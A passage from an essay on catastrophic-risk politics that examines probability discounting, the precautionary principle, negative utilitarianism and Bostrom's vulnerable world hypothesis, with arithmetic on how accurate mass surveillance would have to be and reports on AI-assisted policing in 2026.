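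### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to stop the calculation is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 to deal with a gamble that nobody would pay much to play even though its expected winnings are infinite. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes the idea as attractive, partly because it does not require anyone to give future lives less weight.

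It is hard to draw a line below which probabilities are too small to matter. A *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's paper *In Defence of Fanaticism* sets out the objection to drawing one. Probabilities can be arranged in small steps from certainty down to almost zero. Anyone who prefers a modest sure thing to any prize at the lowest probability must hold, at some step, that even the largest prize at the lower probability is no better than the smallest at the higher one. That seems absurd when the two probabilities hardly differ. Jacob Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that the more plausible moderate views escape some of these arguments, and that the remaining arguments are also a problem for fanaticism.

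Even if Barrett is right, discounting tiny probabilities would hardly change how we treat a risk of one in six, or even one in a thousand. It matters mainly in the last stages of a campaign, when each further measure changes the odds very slightly. Even then, officials could avoid it by combining a thousand small measures into one large one. The paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* argues that discounting would not defeat the view that our effects on the far future matter most.

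A more useful rule for politics may be to discount poorly grounded probabilities, whatever their size. A ruler can easily invent a worse catastrophe, and exaggerating tips the calculation in his favor. Citizens could require him to justify his figures before they give him new powers. But they should not require a precedent, since physicists in 1940 had good reasons to take an atomic bomb seriously although nobody had built one.

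### The risks that precautions create

Many environmental laws and treaties rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before they have proof of it. In the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

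In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids unproven risks forbids every option. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people look at part of the situation. They notice losses more than missed gains, picture a disaster without asking how likely it is, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

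The objection applies especially to a near-zero target. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a later passage in which Sunstein imagines a universal ban on any action with a 1 per cent chance of significant harm and concludes that it would probably end in paralysis. Thorstad notes that Ord and others have argued against developing the means to deflect asteroids because the same technology could steer an asteroid towards Earth, which they consider the greater danger.

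A security programme can also cause a loss that lasts as long as the future it protects. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, gives an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilization 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the whole future is worth 100 units, its expected value is 99 units without the world government and 95 with it. Following Bostrom's rule of thumb "Maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still mean accepting the world government.

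The figures are invented, and a smaller permanent loss would reverse the result. But the example is a counterexample to the claim that the vastness of the future outweighs any loss of liberty. Unlike a temporary curfew, a permanent loss of liberty does more harm the larger the future is, so it can outweigh the benefit of a small reduction in risk.

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein still defended a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For such risks, regulators may do well to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Like Jonas's rule, maximin works well when only one of two policies risks a catastrophe, but it gives much less guidance when both do.

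### A negative aim with absolute priority

Philosophers have considered what follows if reducing suffering is the only thing that counts. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that people will certainly experience if they go on living, so if the ruler's only duty is to minimize suffering, he ought to use it. Smart called this ruler the "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the act would obviously be wicked.

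The world-exploder has a negative aim, to end suffering, and he achieves it completely by killing everyone. A campaign against extinction also has a negative aim, which is to prevent exactly what he does. Two people could therefore each pursue a negative aim without limit and be bitter enemies.

Popper was not committed to using the weapon. Alongside reducing suffering, he held two other principles, which Smart shortened to "No tyranny" and "Tolerate the tolerant". In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, thought that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be the kind of negative utilitarian targeted by the example.

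The unsigned web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* argues that suffering exists throughout the living world and that only "a global bioengineering project of unparalleled ambition" could eradicate it. The page describes the policy implications as no less "totalitarian" than those of communism or fascism, though far more compassionate. This goes well beyond Popper, who never proposed redesigning animals, but it is a fair warning about the word "eliminate". A health service can reduce pain one illness at a time, while a plan to abolish pain everywhere would have to reach every creature that can feel it.

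In defence of negative utilitarianism, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) argues that killing everyone might not reduce suffering. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, and if all sentient life died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Negative utilitarians also have practical reasons to cooperate with people who want to live. Knutsson's main reply is that ordinary utilitarians face the same problem, since their theory would make it right to kill everyone and replace them with beings who were happier overall. He rejects the defence that good utilitarians would train themselves never to consider such acts, because the theory would still count the killing as right in some cases and might imply that a president or dictator should be prepared to do it.

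Knutsson makes a good case that negative utilitarianism is no worse than its rival in this respect, but people living under a ruler who follows either theory would still be in danger. The danger comes from giving one aim unlimited priority, whether the aim is to reduce suffering, increase happiness or prevent extinction.

Rights can limit that priority if they work as constraints, ruling out certain acts even when those acts would produce a better result overall. A government bound by a right against torture may not torture one prisoner to prevent two others from being tortured. Smart doubted that Popper's ban on tyranny was a constraint of this kind. He thought consequences could justify it, because even a benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and he pointed out that the world-exploder leaves no long run. If the ban rests only on consequences, it fails exactly when a ruler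 claims that everything is at stake, so it can hold in that case only if tyranny wrongs people whatever its results.

Many defenders of rights would allow an exception to avert an otherwise certain disaster. They need not allow one for a measure that lowers the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Some risk of that size will always exist, so an exception that covered it would suspend the right permanently.

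## The vulnerable world hypothesis, premise by premise

A government that wants extraordinary powers to prevent a catastrophe usually has to say what the catastrophe is. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers a case for such powers that doesn't depend on identifying a particular catastrophe. He suggests that if people keep inventing things, perhaps they will eventually invent something that makes devastation almost certain, unless governments can by then prevent far more than they can today.

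Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or an invention. Most of the balls drawn have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People who drew one could not put it back, because they have no way to un-invent a technology.

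### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main thought experiment begins with a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines they had instead learned that a battery, a metal object and some glass were enough.

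Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop their work without telling them why. Suppose he and Albert Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Students forced out of their field would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it for themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but pieces would have remained everywhere. The police would have raided homes and rewarded informers to find them, and perhaps shot people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

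Although the story is no evidence that such a technology exists, it shows how little governments had to do with our escape. Bombs are hard to make because of the properties of uranium and plutonium, which nobody chose and nobody fully understood in 1933.

### What the hypothesis states

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, people who go on developing technology will at some point be able to do things that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for today's world order, and he defines it by three features:

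- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
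- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a halving of world GDP for over a decade. Nothing in modern history comes close. The two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed less than half that share of the population, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15 per cent at most. But the threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom wanted a harm just large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thought even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

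Bostrom's definition omits the period within which devastation has to be extremely likely. Read literally, it would cover a technology that created a constant and fairly modest risk of 1 in 100 per century, because a catastrophe would be practically certain over a million years. He clearly has something more urgent in mind, since in one of his scenarios civilization probably falls within a few years. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis because of what may happen over a million years and have no reason to think that an emergency is near.

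### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

In a type-1 vulnerability, such as "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage one attack could do. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if those five people could instead use the year to make a germ that kills billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

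A type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a reason to cause the destruction. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each government would have had a reason to attack, if only because it knew that the other had the same reason. Hobbes argued that distrust gives individuals a similar reason to attack each other.

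In a type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage, and the combined damage ruins civilization. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which our emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius and clean energy would cost much more than it does. People would do this damage by driving to work and heating their homes, without wanting to hurt anyone.

A type-0 vulnerability is an accident. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the Earth. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, or 8 at the most. It reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium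 in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations correctly ruled that out.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) argues that the safety case physicists once made for experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would meet "much more formidable resistance today" because of research on existential risk. It also warns against letting every new disaster hypothesis paralyse science, because anyone can come up with many disasters that have a tiny probability but would cause enormous losses.

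### The argument by elimination

Bostrom lists four things that could stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He argues that the first two are too weak to protect against the whole range of possible black balls. If he is right, such protection requires the last two.

Restricting all technology would mean stopping inventive work nearly everywhere, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding especially dangerous research, such as cheaper ways of enriching uranium, and trying to develop protective technologies before destructive ones. But some weapons may always be easier to build than the defences against them. The mathematician John von Neumann was already pessimistic about selective restriction in 1955. *The Returns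 to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his argument that the sciences are too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful parts, and that attempts to keep military research secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade".

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, although changing motives looks more promising because easy bombs would matter much less if nobody wanted to use them. The estimate is low because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, and therefore how many people would have to misuse it to devastate civilization. Bostrom proposes to treat each power of ten for that number as roughly equally likely.

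He gives no worked example, so here is one. Suppose that 10,000 people would misuse a technology, and that the number needed for devastation is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. All 10,000 are then certainly enough. Cutting their number to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, that range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, of one of the four steps, so the risk falls by 0.30 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent.

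This result depends on there being many potential destroyers. Suppose a single person could end civilization. If the expected number of people who would try and succeed is 20 per century, halving it still leaves disaster practically certain. If the expected number is only 0.02, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent, and halving the number cuts that chance to about 1 per cent. Persuasion, psychiatric care and better politics would then be worth a great deal.

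Changing ordinary motives is difficult too. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people. If everyone became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would avert disaster only for technologies that offer savings of between 1 and 2 per cent. He is more hopeful about conflicts between states, where a few governments could make a large difference by trusting one another as Finland and Sweden do.

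More specific measures also have gaps. Keeping a discovery secret does not stop others from making it themselves. Controls on materials do not work when the material is as common as glass, and punishment does not deter people who are ready to die.

Bostrom's remaining options are policing and governance. States would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop any individual who began preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear cameras around their necks. A global institution or dominant power would have to forbid states to use a technology destructively and enforce the ban. Some dangers would require both measures. If one person with a germ could kill billions, no country could be allowed to opt out of surveillance, even to protect its citizens' constitutional right to privacy.

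Bostrom concludes that the two together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities", but type-0 accidents are an exception. In such an accident, as he defines it, even perfectly coordinated leaders would go ahead because they believe the technology is safe. A world government with cameras everywhere could make the same mistake as the Castle Bravo scientists, and fewer outsiders might be free to point it out.

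### Why the system would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to set up surveillance after a particular black ball appeared. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a popular blogger then explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might have days or even hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

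Agreements between states can take even longer. For decades the superpowers lived with a threat of annihilation that both acknowledged. They and other countries spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons and have still only partly disarmed. Bostrom notes that governments did much better with the ozone layer, though manufacturers could find substitutes for the harmful chemicals.

Bostrom suggests states might build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could use to take total control, but he thinks the risk might be worth taking. A system designed carefully in a calm period might also spare people a much worse one that a frightened government would build during a crisis.

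The timing argument is hard to dismiss, because surveillance on this scale would take years to set up. But a government could have made the same argument in 1900 and could make it again in 2100, since the absence of a visible danger never counts against it. The argument also removes the check Popper relied on, the reports of victims, because it requires the government to act before there are any victims or even a known threat.

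Bostrom describes a slower possibility, in which a black-ball technology might at first require special equipment and years of training, so that for some time only a few laboratory workers could misuse it. Screening those workers more closely would reduce the risk while governments prepared more lasting measures. The case for building the whole system now depends on how likely the sudden version is compared with the slow one, which Bostrom does not estimate.

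### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson, who admires Bostrom's work, responded to the paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were warning at the time that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs and computer hacking, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The deadliest weapons had become far more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar a nuclear weapon was about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in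 the damage that small actors do.

Bostrom can reply that the hypothesis requires only one exception, which may arrive without a trend. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from a graph of the explosive power of bombs up to 1944. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, insisted that the atomic bomb would "never go off". Still, if neither a rising trend nor a flat one would be strong evidence, believers and sceptics are both relying mainly on intuition.

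Hanson also worried about reasoning from extremes. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thought policy built around very unlikely disasters might go wrong in the same way, because for every extreme scenario that favours more governance, someone can invent another that favours less. He also said existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggested studying the official response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. Bostrom's paper doesn't really answer this. He deliberately said "almost nothing" about the downsides of stronger governance because he considered them well known already. Bostrom could reply that bad institutions are a reason to build better ones, and Hanson, who has worked on that problem for decades, would agree.

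Another doubt concerns how many people want a catastrophe. Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) separates people who would use mass destruction to achieve a goal from those who want it for its own sake. Governments can sometimes negotiate with the first group. The second is much smaller, and probably less competent and less well connected. Brewer also points out that very few people do the terrible things they already could. Perhaps such acts are harder than they look, the people who want to commit them are incompetent, or existing precautions work better than we think.

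Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He mentions Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. If anyone could make a bomb in a kitchen, the incompetence of would-be attackers would not protect their victims. Brewer's point is therefore strongest for weapons that require skill and patience, as all weapons of mass destruction have so far. Bostrom is more convincing about the weapons that are easiest to make, although his figure of one in a million is a guess. Wars between states, "worse global warming" and laboratory accidents can lead to catastrophe without anyone wanting it.

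### Drawing faster, or looking into the urn

Some defenders of rapid progress accept the urn metaphor but reach the opposite conclusion about policy. They assume that the urn contains an antidote to every black ball, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus. If it contains one black ball and one antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black ball first, but they are safe if they draw both together. So it seems better to have many inventors drawing at once, and drawing quickly, so that if an antidote comes second, it comes soon after.

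Drawing many balls at once helps little unless people draw a large part of the urn. If the black ball and its antidote are among 100 balls and people draw ten at a time, the black ball comes out in an earlier batch than the antidote about 45 per cent of the time. Drawing quickly helps more, but only if people can also produce and distribute the antidote quickly. One person can release a virus in an afternoon, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Bostrom also doubts that every danger has an antidote, and notes that delaying a dangerous invention by even a month could matter if defences are improving in the meantime. Defenders of progress have a stronger argument when they warn that a clumsy ban on one field can delay protective discoveries from that field.

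In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2025) objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, although engineers build each technology on others in steps they can explain. He argues that researchers could therefore map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and find the dangerous branches in advance. He compares this to how a good mechanic can find a fault among a car's thousands of parts by knowing which parts do what. He suggests starting with methods that aerospace planners have used to rank technologies by many uncertain criteria.

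Bostrom had already accepted that the balls might have different textures that give some clue to their colour. Ćirković concedes that his map might count as "risk assessment", which is on Bostrom's list of useful but limited measures. An assessment lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it, and it can raise the risk if the wrong people learn from it where to look.

A thought experiment by Nielsen shows how serious this problem could be. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could start a magnesium fire that spreads across the planet. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example illustrates a general difficulty. The inhabitants would need to learn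 a good deal of chemistry to identify this danger, and by then they would know how to start the fire.

Ćirković also proposes reducing the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks produces people who hate humanity. His example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but if he is right, total surveillance meant to stop such people might also create more of them. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a few thousand more would hardly change the risk if there are already thousands of potential destroyers, but if there are only two or three, oppression could easily double it.

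### A friendly world

Nielsen calls a rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis." In one version, people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. Nielsen believed something like this for most of his life, and he suspects many scientists still do without having thought about it. He now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously enough to doubt whether open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

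He regards the two hypotheses as the ends of a continuum. Both could even be true, because Nielsen writes of civilization being extinguished, while Bostrom sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of humanity. A technology might let small groups kill a fifth of humanity every few decades without threatening the survival of civilization.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual sense. It concerns all possible future technologies, most of which nobody has thought of. Even a disaster would not prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable. People can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, all of which would have been hard to predict. But a government that acts on the hypothesis will be relying on a judgment that no experiment is likely to correct.

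### General protection and particular dangers

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers a *pro tanto* reason for total surveillance and world government, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and does not claim that they are desirable all things considered. A later essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe, *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), says that "none of this seems very appealing" and again does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against. Critics who accuse Bostrom of recommending a worldwide police state have therefore misread him, although he does advise people with influence over policing and global governance to consider that fundamental changes may be the only solution.

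Bostrom's conclusion depends on the word "general". He argues that only strong policing and strong governance together would give civilization a general ability to stabilize itself against whatever comes out of the urn. For particular dangers, he recommends much more ordinary measures. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous germs, strengthen the treaty against biological weapons, and have a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that laboratories don't need their own machines to make it. Popper would have recognized these as piecemeal engineering, because scientists can complain that a licensing rule is pointless and a legislature can repeal it.

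Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not work for long. That is true, but he considers each measure separately, rejects it for failing to cover everything, and does not show how much several could achieve together. If five independent measures each stopped half of all attempts, only 1 attempt in 32 would succeed. That would be a great improvement for a weapon that a handful of skilled groups might try to build in a century. For a bomb that 8,000 people could make at home, it would still mean 250 ruined cities, and in practice the number would probably be higher because the measures would tend to fail together.

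People therefore need the general ability mainly if they insist on being safe from the easiest and most destructive technologies anyone can imagine. This is the near-zero target again, and it determines how far the powers have to reach. Inspectors looking for dangerous germs can leave bakeries and bookshops alone, but if they had to look for anything anybody might ever invent, they couldn't rule out any place in advance.

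## Watching everyone in order to stop a few

Criminal law mostly works after the event. The police catch a burglar, a court punishes him, and the punishment deters other would-be burglars. Societies tolerate the burglaries that happen anyway, but they could not tolerate attacks by the apocalyptic residual, whom the threat of prison would not deter. When one attack can kill a million people, convicting the attacker afterwards protects hardly anyone, so the police have to stop him while he is preparing.

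A person preparing an attack may look like anyone else. Police often uncover plots because plotters work in groups, and members of groups recruit, quarrel and boast until somebody reports them. Police lack that advantage against a person who works alone with ordinary materials. They also can't wait for him to acquire a criminal record if his first serious crime could destroy a city. States would therefore have to watch everybody, and Bostrom adds that success would depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether the police can tell them apart from innocent activities. The police would have many chances to discover a bomb that takes a month to build, but very few to discover a germ that somebody could grow overnight in a yoghurt maker.

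The argument for mass surveillance applies mainly to dangers that individuals can cause. When millions of people cause the harm together, as with climate change, officials can penalize them afterwards and let a few escape. Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance might even do harm when the danger is war between states, because the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

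### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls such a system the High-tech Panopticon, after a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 1780s. One guard could look into any cell, and no prisoner knew when he was looking. Bentham relied on this uncertainty because a guard cannot look everywhere at once, whereas Bostrom's system uses software to watch everybody all the time.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device hung around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to a data centre, where software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who watches and listens. The officer may speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an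 explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest the few people who ignore repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and cars. Encryption would not hide people's messages, since the cameras would capture what they type.

The system also has safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a variant, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten find it suspicious. That would somewhat reduce the officers' power, but 8 million alarms would require 800 million viewings.

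In 2019 Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person a year. He considered that price affordable and expected falling costs to make the system possible soon. For 8 billion people, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. That was slightly more than 1 per cent of world GDP in 2019 at market exchange rates, but less than 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

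Bostrom expected the system to save money even if there were no catastrophe to prevent, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and much of the spending on police, courts and prisons. He may be right, but officials would then have a reason to keep the tags for catching burglars even if the danger of mass destruction passed.

### How accurate the system would have to be

Bostrom's guess of one potential destroyer per million people comes to 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. Suppose all of them are plotting and the software examines everybody once.

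If software monitors 8 billion people, 8,000 of them plotters, and flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent, it raises about 8 million false alarms. Even if it catches every plotter, only about one flagged person in a thousand is guilty. Bostrom guessed that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. That would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, and to keep the number that low, the software could flag no more than 1 innocent person in 10,000.

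The software can also miss plotters. If *m* is the chance of missing any given plotter, the chance of stopping all 8,000 is (1 − *m*)⁸⁰⁰⁰. A system that misses 1 per cent lets about 80 through. If one success is fatal and people want a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the system can miss no more than about 1 plotter in 800,000.

Both requirements depend on how many plotters there are, and a smaller number makes one of them easier and the other harder:

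| Plotters among 8 billion people | False-alarm rate that gives 100 innocents per plotter | Miss rate that gives a 99% chance of stopping them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 800 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 800 |

The system might still be possible despite these figures, because in Bostrom's description a false alarm usually leads to an officer looking at a screen rather than to prison. If each look takes ten minutes, about 170,000 officers could deal with 8 million alarms in one working day. The burden would be much heavier if the software checked people every day and flagged 0.1 per cent of them each time. An innocent person would then have almost a one in three chance of at least one alarm in a year. In practice, the alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as chemists, farmers and people with unusual hobbies.

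A second check can remove many false alarms. If officers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people whom the software flags, only 80,000 remain, or ten for each plotter. But if the officers also wrongly clear one plotter in a hundred, 80 plotters go free. Requiring both checks to flag a person before acting reduces false alarms but increases misses, while acting on a flag from either one does the opposite.

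Better evidence can improve both rates. Suppose a plotter needs ten days to prepare and has a one in four chance of escaping notice each day. If the days are independent, his chance of escaping on all ten is about one in a million, good enough even for the strictest entry in the table. But the days are not independent if he has found a blind spot. Researchers recently fooled number-plate readers by covering a car in specially designed patterns, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a daily newsletter on surveillance. A driver could use the same trick every day.

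How accurate a surveillance system needs to be depends on the weapon. If each of 8,000 plotters could destroy one city, a system that missed 1 per cent of them would save 7,920 cities. If one plotter could release a germ that killed billions, the same system would be almost useless. The same problem limits Bostrom's milder suggestion that only "individuals of heightened concern" should wear tags. Even a list of 80 million people that included 99 per cent of the plotters, which would be a remarkable feat of detection, would leave 80 plotters without tags.

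### What police could do by late 2026

Organizations that collect warnings have often been unable to read them. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. The journalist James Ball, who worked on Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected far more than it could analyse in real time. He adds that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watches what they record.

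Ball (2026) argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that AI has removed this limit, so governments with enough money can now choose whether to have pervasive surveillance. Language models can interpret messages and images as well as store them. In his hypothetical example, federal agents use legally bought data to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. AI-run personas join the private chat groups where residents organize a protest, and the police load the residents' faces into their recognition systems before the protest starts. Ball says all the technology for this is already in widespread use.

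Police forces have installed many of the parts of a system for watching everyone. In November 2026 the Hong Kong police announced that they would add AI face recognition to the city's street cameras, with a target of 60,000 cameras by 2028, as Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) reports. An inspector must approve each search, and the police may keep the data for up to 180 days. British police are using live face recognition in two London boroughs as part of a campaign against knife crime. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) reports that a growing network of AI cameras tracks pedestrians and drivers in Trenton, New Jersey. American police also use software that combines information from many sources in one "real-time crime center", which NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes as a significant expansion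 of their reach.

These systems mostly look for people or cars that the police can already describe. Bostrom's system would have to recognize a stranger's preparations for an attack, probably indoors and perhaps with a weapon nobody has seen before. Finding a known critic in a crowd is much easier. AI has therefore brought the political dangers of the Panopticon closer than the protection it was meant to give. Greater accuracy would not remove those dangers. Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, considers face recognition too dangerous for police use even if fully accurate.

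A dispute between the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, was partly about mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the department use Claude for such surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department insisted on "any lawful use", which has some democratic appeal because it lets lawmakers, rather than a supplier, set the limits. Amodei answered that the law had not caught up with the technology. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September an appeals court upheld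 the company's resulting ban from military contracts, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant the request.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

When the Dallas police bought more AI cameras in 2026, they said the cameras could recognize faces but that they did not plan to use this feature, as Wood (2026) reported in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*. They may be sincere, but a later police chief could start using the feature without installing any new cameras.

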